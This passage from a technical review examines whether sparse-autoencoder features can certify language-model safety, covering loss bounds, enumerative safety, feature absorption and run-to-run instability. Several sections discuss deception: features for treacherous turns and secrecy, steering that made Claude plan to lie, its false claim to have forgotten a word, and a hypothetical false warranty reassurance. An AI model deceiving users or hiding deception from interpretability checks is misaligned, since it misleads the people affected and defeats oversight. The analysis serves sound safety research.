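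Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter. They ask whether the SAE reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour to support a useful bound, and they use "faithfulness" only in this sense. They say they are not trying to find the tightest bound or explain why language models generalise. In their conclusion, they describe the certificate as a criterion, specific to one distribution of text, for using an SAE as a "cautious interpretive lens". The certificate does not establish that any feature means what its label suggests or has the effects people attribute to it.

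The certificate is therefore best read as a measure of the SAE's quality, and beating a uniform guess is a very low standard. A predictor based only on how common each token is would do much better than a uniform guess among 128,000 tokens. At layer 4, the patched model's top prediction matches the original's less than 1% of the time, yet its loss of 15.71 bits still beats the uniform guess. Layer 20 receives a non-vacuous certificate although the two models' top predictions differ almost two thirds of the time.

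The loss gap would be easier to interpret as a measure of the SAE's quality. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the gap at layer 30 alone shows, with 95% confidence, that replacing the activation changes the loss by at most about 1.12 bits on average. A reader can compare this with the original loss of 5.29 bits to judge whether the SAE is good enough for a given purpose.

Even the gap can mislead, because two models may have the same loss for different reasons. In the February paper's test of Gemma-2B, the gap fell from 0.50 bits to 0.14 on random tokens. It fell because neither model could predict random tokens, not because the SAE had improved.

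### The feature pool

At layer 30, the term for unseen features is of little use for safety, because the pool of known features contains 130,700 of the dictionary's 131,072, or 99.7%. Showing that ordinary text needs only features in this pool excludes just 372 features, so it places almost no limit on what the model might represent.

Shrinking the pool even modestly makes the bound much looser. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only features that appeared at least 50 times in the calibration text. The pool still held 86% of the dictionary, but 89% of held-out texts now activated at least one feature outside it, and the certificate rose from 7.92 to 22.89 bits. A 32-token text can have up to 2,048 feature activations, so a rare feature has many chances to appear.

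Patching barely changed the model's loss, which went from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The certificate is much worse because, like the worst-case proofs, it assumes the greatest possible harm, in this case that a single missing feature could raise the loss by the full 16.97 bits. Measuring the actual difference would give a much lower bound, but that bound would barely depend on the pool.

### Average loss and harmful behaviour

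A low average loss on web text is also very weak evidence about rare harmful acts. If one text in a million triggers a behaviour that changes the loss on that text by the maximum of 16.97 bits, the average changes by 0.000017 bits, about 1/12,000 of the margin in the direct bound with 10,000 texts. Harmful behaviour need not increase the loss, because the loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, and some of that text is harmful or deceptive.

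Hoeffding's inequality would still apply if the loss were replaced with a score that is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, but it is poorly suited to rare events. It would need about 150 trillion samples to bring the margin down to one in ten million at 95% confidence. The $3/n$ rule would need 30 million trials, all without a harmful reply, and neither calculation would use the SAE.

An SAE that preserves predictions well on average may still damage a particular ability. With the SAE at layer 30, the patched Llama scores 61.9% accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of what an ambiguous word refers to, compared with 70.5% for the original. With the SAE at layer 24, it scores 64.6%, even though the certificate there is looser.

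Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar mismatch between two kinds of SAE for GPT-2 Small. One kind was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was also trained to preserve the information that simple linear predictors could extract from the activations. On 2,048 web texts, the second kind kept the model's predictions 1 to 3% closer to those of the original model. But on prompts where the model has to work out which of two named people receives something, it was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the second kind in all three pairs of SAEs.

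## Ruling out a behaviour by listing the features

A bound on average loss can miss rare behaviour. An older idea for covering such behaviour, sometimes called enumerative safety, is to list everything the model can represent. The argument is that if people knew all of a model's features and none of them served deception, the model could not deceive anyone on any input, including untested ones.

### The argument and its premises

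In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought that a full list of a model's features would be a significant step towards confidence that the model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. A network's activations can take too many values to check one by one, but a list of features is finite, so someone could go through it and make a statement about every feature. The list might also reveal dangers nobody had thought of, because it would include features nobody was looking for.

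Superposition makes a model's features hard to list because their directions overlap. If every feature had its own neuron, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. If the features were directions at right angles, researchers could find one, remove it and search what remained. When features overlap, removing one direction also removes part of the others. Elhage and colleagues therefore count any method that lists all the features as a solution to superposition.

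Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper, returned to the idea a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He wants to support claims like "a model will never lie", which have to hold even on unfamiliar inputs. He writes that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over" if researchers can solve superposition and then scale the analysis up to large models. He calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

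The argument needs several premises. An SAE splits an activation into features and an error:

$$x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its strength, $b$ is a fixed offset and $e$ is the reconstruction error, or leftover. To conclude that a model cannot show some behaviour, someone who has found no feature for it on the list must also establish that:

1. The list is complete. The dictionary contains every feature that the model uses.
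2. The labels are right. A feature labelled "French text" has no second role that the label leaves out.
3. The behaviour needs a feature of its own. The model cannot produce it by combining features that serve other purposes.
4. The leftover is harmless. Nothing in $e$ can produce the behaviour.

When a dictionary lacks a feature that the model uses, either that feature's contribution to $x$ ends up in $e$, or the SAE approximates it with other features. In the second case, a reader sees only a combination of harmless-looking labels. An incomplete list is therefore dangerous to the extent that $e$ or such a combination can cause the behaviour.

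### What the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries missed

The large dictionaries of 2024 were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, took the five most active features at the last token and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that concept.

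Templeton and colleagues also looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in text. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features that were ever active, and it had an even chance of including a concept that occurred roughly once in 12 million tokens. The same relationship held for the smaller dictionaries. They concluded that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion active features.

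This is a serious problem for a safety argument, because the most dangerous knowledge or the trigger for a hidden behaviour may be very rare. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a trillion active features to include one for a phrase that occurs once in a trillion tokens. Templeton and colleagues did not know whether the relevant frequency is the one in the model's training data or the SAE's. If it is the SAE's, people could train the SAE on extra text about a rare subject. But they would have to know which subject to add, and a full list of features was meant to help with dangers that nobody had thought of.

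The training data for these SAEs also contained no images and no conversations in the format people use with Claude. Many features still responded to pictures of the things they stood for, which suggests that a dictionary can work well outside its training data. But the model may also use features there that the dictionary lacks.

GPT-4's performance drops to that of a model trained with 10% of the computation when a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations, which is evidence that the features are incomplete. The size of the drop doesn't show which abilities suffered, so it gives no reason to think that the missing part is irrelevant to safety.

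### How much a larger dictionary would recover

Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

$L$ is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary, and $k$ is the number active at once. The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain $n$, so it would remain even with infinitely many features.

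With 16 million features and 128 active at once, the formula gives about 0.05 for the first term and 0.18 for the second, so 23% of the variance is unexplained. Halving the first term would take about 23 times as many features, or nearly 400 million, and would lower the total only to about 20%. The floor of 18% is an extrapolation far beyond any dictionary Gao and colleagues trained. They had not expected to need a second term, but it made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, and perhaps some noise.

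Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used about 247,000 activations to fit a linear function that predicts the error from the activation. Depending on the dictionary, this function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, which they summarise as about half. The squared length of the error was even more predictable, with a linear function usually explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance.

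They take this to mean that an SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces of the activations. But predicting an error falls far short of understanding it. The prediction uses the whole activation, including everything that no feature describes, and produces another unlabelled vector.

Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that a linear function can predict and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. Wider dictionaries reduced the linear part. When the number of active features stayed the same, the nonlinear part in the middle layers of the Gemma models stayed about the same size while the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. In some other layers it shrank somewhat.

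If the nonlinear part consisted of features the SAE had not learned, another SAE should be able to find them. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the second, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These modest differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. A slower, more thorough method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

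Small and large dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens. Some kinds of text may therefore remain poorly covered as dictionaries grow, and an average over many texts would not show this.

### Why 99.96% can be misleading

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Delisle and Tan report SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss a third of the variance that is likely to matter most for the meaning of a text.

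A few entries in the residual stream can be enormous at certain tokens. These massive activations help control where attention goes and can be almost the same whatever the text is about. In Qwen's middle layer, they put about 99.89% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction almost exactly gets a very good score even if it reproduces nothing else.

Let $w$ be the share of the variance along the dominant direction. If the SAE makes almost no error there, then

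$$\text{unexplained share elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w}$$

For Qwen, the overall unexplained share is about 0.037% and $1-w$ is about 0.11%, so the unexplained share elsewhere is 33%. The overall share understates the error there by a factor of about 890. Delisle and Tan checked this formula on nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%.

Across the models they tested, the SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Their dictionaries were small, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions and 64 active at once, so larger ones would probably do better. The problem also affects SAEs released by others. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. In some other collections,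 rescaling the activations before training greatly reduces this discrepancy.

### Labels for millions of features

Even a complete list of features would be of little use if the labels were unreliable. Researchers measure a label's precision, which is the share of the places it describes where the feature is active, and its recall, which is the share of the feature's activations that the label covers. Low recall is especially worrying here, because the feature may have another role in the cases the label leaves out.

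Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" has perfect recall because it covers all of these cases, but it also covers many where the feature is off. An earlier scoring method depended mostly on recall, so it gave this label a high score. Gao and colleagues used a method that needs little compute and describes each feature with short patterns of tokens. The patterns for one feature had 97% precision and 56% recall, while those for another had 6% precision and 5% recall. A label in ordinary English might describe the second feature better, but checking the precision of such labels takes a great deal of compute.

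People often name a feature after the passages on which it is most active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that this gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had noticed that weak activations were less specific and also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, but they were not too concerned because strong activations have the most effect on what the model does. That is reasonable for describing what a feature usually does, but a guarantee also has to cover inputs on which many weak activations add up.

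There are also far too many features for people to check. Checking the 12 million active features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary at one minute each would take one person 23 years without a break. In practice, other models write most of the labels. Olah thinks this kind of automation may be necessary, but he questions whether people should trust an AI system to audit the safety of AI systems. He adds that ways around this problem would probably make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

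### Deceiving without a deception feature

Templeton and colleagues warned that a model can represent lies without telling any. The features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet include ones for treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy. The passages that activated these features included dialogue about waiting for revenge and a comment about companies that introduce adverts once they dominate a market. A model needs to represent such things to predict its training text, and an assistant needs to represent them to recognise a scam. The claim that no feature represents deception would therefore be false for almost any useful model, including an honest one.

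Elhage and colleagues anticipated this in 2022 and suggested a subtler claim, that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. This could be true of a model that understands deception but does not practise it. A list of features isn't enough to establish the claim, which also requires tracing how the features affect one another.

A model may also deceive someone without using any feature labelled "deception". Models often reach a result by combining features that each represent only part of it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence whose correct completion was Sacramento, the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then removed features from a middle layer one at a time. The five with the greatest effect on the answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. None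 represented Sacramento, although a later layer may well have had such a feature.

The features that mattered were also not the most active ones. Across the prompt, the California feature ranked only 97th by activity and the Lakers feature 70th. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable example, and that the same method found few interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

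Deception could arise in a similar way. Suppose a customer asks whether a warranty covers water damage. The model's active features represent warranties, water damage, a reassuring tone and a customer hoping for good news. If the later layers turn this combination into "Yes, you're covered" when the warranty excludes water damage, the answer is false even though every active feature has an innocent label.

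Templeton and colleagues studied a case in which Claude replied untruthfully. They asked it to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do on request, and it claimed to have done so. One of the features active just before the reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum strength, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted the conflict feature's role. Someone searching a list of features for those related to deception could easily have missed it.

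In another test, raising the secrecy feature to five times its maximum led Claude to plan to lie to the user. This is good evidence that the feature can cause deception, but not that the feature is always necessary for deception.

Even unrelated features can add up to an unwanted output. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, an attacker could exploit the interference between features by slightly changing many inputs. With changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable once superposition formed. The researchers hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real models comes from superposition.

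### What the leftover can do

In Gemma 2 9B, the later layers use both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error, which makes the error more of a concern. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction does more damage than a random change of the same size. Later researchers found that the difference disappears when the reconstruction is compared with a change in the direction from one real activation to another. A typical SAE error therefore seems to affect the model about as much as a small step towards the activation for some other text. This is quite different from harmless noise, but it doesn't show that the error carries any particular behaviour.

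Templeton and colleagues suggested a more limited goal than listing every feature. Researchers might find the features that must be active before a model gives advice on making weapons, and suppress them to obtain high assurance that it will not give that advice. This would avoid having to label millions of other features, but the assurance would still depend on the model having no other way to produce the same advice.

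Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a behaviour suppressed through SAE features can still be recovered through the part of the activation that the features leave out. The behaviour may never return by itself, but a guarantee has to rule out its return, and suppressing the known features is not enough to do that.

### Replies to these objections

The most direct reply is to train larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries include rarer concepts. Gao and colleagues tested whether their SAEs had a feature for each of 61 known distinctions, such as positive and negative sentiment, and the results generally improved with size. More features would therefore close some of the gaps from 2024. But in the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly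 for these models as the dictionaries grew.

A list of features can also be too long to be useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features and only one active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each possible activation its own feature. The list would be complete, but going through it would mean checking every possible activation, which the features were supposed to avoid. Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but they tend to divide concepts more finely as they grow. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

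Another reply is to treat the error as a component in its own right instead of waiting for it to disappear. The equation $x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$ is exact with $e$ included, so nothing is missing from the description. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense component to the SAE for subspaces that sparse features fail to capture. They also found that the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the model could predict up to about 10% of the total error, which may help explain where some of it comes from.

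Delisle and Tan did something similar for the dominant direction. They removed it from the activations, trained the SAE on what was left and then added it back. With the same number of active features, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

Treating the error as a component makes the gap explicit, but the component still has no label, so a safety argument would need a limit on what it can do. The loss gap in Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate limits only the error's average effect on predictions. The crosscoder proof allows for the worst-case effect, but it gives an uninformative bound for the whole model.

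Olah suggests that features may be organised in a way that makes their sheer number easier to handle. In vision models, researchers have found families of features that differ only in some variable, such as orientation or size, with connections that vary in the same regular way. Language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y", which would form a family with two variables. He compares this to a large database, which people can understand through its structure without reading every entry. If a short description covered thousands of features, people would have far fewer things to check.

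Most of his examples come from vision models, because superposition has made such structure harder to find in language models. A guarantee would also require proof that every feature in a family fits the description, since a single exception could produce the behaviour being ruled out.

Some critics of listing would look for the general mechanisms that produce features. A model that can deceive people in new situations probably relies on a general way of doing so, which no particular fact or story in its training data would explain. On this view, a feature for biding one's time is a clue to where such a mechanism might be. This approach considers combinations of features, because mechanisms combine them. But it loses the main advantage of a complete list, since there is no established way to tell when every mechanism has been found.

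## Checking whether the features are the model's own units

A proof can use any description of a model, because a bad description only loosens the bound. But an argument such as "the deception feature is off, so the model isn't representing deception" assumes that the feature is a unit the model itself uses. The argument works only if the feature is active whenever the concept is present and isn't just an accident of one training run or of the text used.

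### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a harmless case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The dictionary has separate features for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and tokens that start with capital "L". Anyone who knows about both can combine them and lose very little.

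Feature absorption is a worse kind of splitting. In another SAE, at layer 3 of the same model, feature 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", a word the model can spell. A narrower feature, 1085, activates on "short", "SHORT" and other variants.

To find where the information about the first letter had gone, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations best separating S-words from other words. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Deleting feature 1085 hurt the model's ability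 to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other feature. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, deleting the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

The training loss rewards this arrangement. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". Suppose that other S-words have the activation $p$ and "short" has the activation $p+c$. A dictionary with the features $p$ and $c$ needs both of them for "short", and their strengths add up to 2. Now replace the second feature with $d=(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and let the encoder compute

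$$z_p=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((p-c)\cdot x\big),\qquad z_d=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,c\cdot x\big)$$

On other S-words, $z_p$ is 1 and $z_d$ is 0. On "short", $z_p$ is 0 and $z_d$ is about 1.41, and the reconstruction $\sqrt2\,d = p+c$ is exact. The second dictionary makes no errors, uses one active feature instead of two and has a smaller L1 penalty. Training therefore favours it, even though its "starts with S" feature is off for "short".

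Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an SAE on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the narrower one. They proved that this absorption lowers the loss.

They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly replaces it, so they think it probably underestimates the problem.

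### What a silent feature means

A token can start with the letter that feature 6510 represents even when the feature is off. Likewise, deception can be present when the deception feature is off. If a model often processes one kind of deception, such as false reassurance about warranties, the dictionary may have a separate feature for it, and the general deception feature may not activate there. Training a larger dictionary, the usual remedy for missing features, tends to make this kind of absorption more common.

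One possible repair is to ignore individual features and measure how much of the concept's direction the whole reconstruction contains:

$$\sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$$

In the example above, this gives 1 for "short" with either dictionary. But it requires knowing $p$. Chanin and colleagues could find the direction for "starts with S" from labelled examples because everyone agrees on how words are spelled, but there is no such agreement about deception. Anyone who knows $p$ can also measure it in the activation without an SAE. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no SAE identified first letters as well as the probe did.

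### Different runs, different features

SAE training starts from random weights. If the features were the model's own units, training from different random weights should produce nearly the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two SAEs for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no counterpart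 in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 may be too generous a threshold for matching features. Two directions with that similarity are 46 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 77% as long as either one. The threshold is conventional, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses it. It is reasonable for judging whether two features have similar meanings, but a proof about one feature would not carry over to the other.

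Features that appeared in only one run were harder to label on average, though some had very good labels. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of about 0.1. Someone who searched that other dictionary for this concept might have concluded that the model didn't represent it.

Overlap was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, and it rose with longer training. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which suggests that larger ones may not converge on the right list of features.

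Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

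They also found that the unstable features from different runs span roughly the same subspace, so the runs seem to differ in the axes they use within it. Similarly, one person might describe positions in a field by distances north and east, and another by distances along and across a road. Both descriptions are correct, but neither set of axes belongs to the field itself.

This is more useful for describing what a model usually does than for guaranteeing what it will do, because a feature with a small average effect may still have a large effect on a rare input. Claims about the shared subspace, instead of single features, might hold for any run. But the subspace has about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole activation space, so it would be hard to label usefully.

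### No single right size

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

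In one test, researchers moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already represented. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which had 768 features. Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one.

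A second test was whether the features could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary, as if these were activations. It used an average of four of its 2,304 meta-features to describe each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

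Sparsity can again explain this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one needs to be active. This description is sparser, but it hides that the model handles colour and shape separately.

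The evidence against atomic features is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Even a perfect breakdown would not show whether the model uses the whole feature or its parts, because later layers might respond to "Einstein" as a whole. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

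That advice is sensible for exploring a model, but it creates a problem for a guarantee. If one dictionary has a single feature for deception and another splits it into twenty narrower features, "no deception feature is active" means something different in each.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A feature may have a readable label without belonging to the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on models with random weights.

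They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A language model then wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE and used it to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens.

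In many of these comparisons, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer.

A random network can produce readable features because it still treats different tokens differently. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to label, whether or not the model has learned anything about rivers. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each feature responds to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. They claim only that a high average score for the labels doesn't show that SAEs learn anything from trained models.

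Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, every feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They tried this on Gemma 2 2B with several SAE designs. With BatchTopK, the restricted SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one, and its features worked about as well for editing facts in the model's answers. With JumpReLU, the restricted SAE explained 79% of the variance and the fully trained one 85%.

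Calling this a random baseline overstates the result. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Fixing the directions completely reduced the explained variance to 58% and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Learning evidently matters, but the usual tests are not strict enough to show that a particular feature is a unit of the model.

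### Concepts without a feature of their own

Better training might fix many of these problems. A more basic objection is that a model may not consist of readable features at all.

The weak form of the feature hypothesis is that models represent many things as directions in their activations, and there is a lot of evidence for it. The strong form is that a model's whole computation consists of such directions, each of which people can understand on its own. Ruling out a behaviour by listing features requires something like the strong form to be true.

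Critics doubt that every direction has such a meaning. Ordinary computer programs contain variables that make sense only to someone who knows the program, such as a counter for how many times a loop has run. If a language model has variables like these, reading the text that activates them will not reveal what they do. It is also unclear what should count as one concept. A model could have a feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both.

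For safety, the more serious doubt is whether a model has to represent something in order to do it. A chess program that chooses a move by searching thousands of positions stores the move, but may not store the reason for it anywhere. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. A language model could likewise mislead people through many separate habits, without any feature that represents misleading them.

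These examples show only that this is possible, and nobody has shown that language models deceive people in this way. The objection matters little when looking for signs of danger, because a feature that causes deception is worth finding whatever else the model contains, but it matters much more for a guarantee based on a list of features.

### Structure in the model or in the text

The experiments on random networks point to another objection, which is that SAE features may reflect the text as much as the model. Heap and colleagues explain how this could happen. Suppose the vectors that enter a model are already sparse sums, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

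$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths $z$ are the same. This is true whether $W$ is trained or random, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ could recover $z$ without revealing anything about what $W$ does. Non-linear layers break the exact equation, but in small experiments, random networks with ReLUs preserved the sparse structure and may even have strengthened it.

Activations alone can show that some information is present, but not that later layers use it. Researchers can test whether they do by changing a feature and observing the output, as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude's secrecy feature. This is much better evidence, though it applies only to the features and inputs they try.

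Not everything SAEs find comes from the text. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest language differs because its concepts are often rare in the input, while useful chess concepts need not be.

### Taking the weights apart instead

Some critics propose decomposing the weights, because the weights are what training changes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as transcoders approximate a layer with a simpler function of a different form. This makes it hard to relate the approximation to the weights that do the computing. It also makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar text, and a guarantee depends on such predictions.

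Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece adds $u_c$ to the output, scaled by how far the activation points along $v_c$. If the activation is perpendicular to $v_c$, removing the piece doesn't change the output for that input. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces and a remainder term add up to the original weights.

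A weight decomposition is trained so that only a few of its pieces are necessary for any one input, and the others can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, with little effect on the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to prevent feature splitting. An SAE can store "starts with S" twice because only one copy needs to be active at a time. In a weight decomposition, a second copy would count as unnecessary when the first was in use, but leaving it in place would add the same effect again and change the output.

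The method took several steps to reach language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the first version needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. The paper's replacement removed random combinations of unnecessary pieces during training, and worked on slightly larger models. The 2026 version, VPD, searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

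Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the pieces it finds are about as readable as transcoder features, split less, and give a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy under standard training. The method also works on attention layers, where it finds pieces that span several heads. As a demonstration, they rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

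Searching for the most damaging removal is similar to the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues use in their proofs, and much stricter than measuring average reconstruction error. But it isn't a proof, because a better search might find a more damaging removal. Weight decomposition also still depends on data to some extent, because the method uses sample text to judge which pieces are necessary, and a piece that seems unnecessary there might matter on other inputs. Llama-3-8B, the largest model in the certificate experiments, has about 120 times as many parameters as the model that VPD decomposed.

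### When training finds the right features

SAEs provably find the right features under some conditions. The theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* grew out of an observation called neuron resonance, which is that a unit in the autoencoder reliably learns a single feature if it is active about as often as that feature occurs in the data. The paper's training method adjusts each unit's offset to control how often the unit is active, and the theorem shows that this method recovers every feature in data from the paper's statistical model.

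A practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, gives different groups of units different target frequencies. It outperformed other methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters, and Gerasimov and colleagues list it among the methods that make features more consistent across runs. At least some of the instability therefore comes from how people train SAEs, and better methods can reduce it.

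Recovery can still depend heavily on details of the data, such as how common each feature is. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

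Artificial data of this kind have several properties that language models are not known to share:

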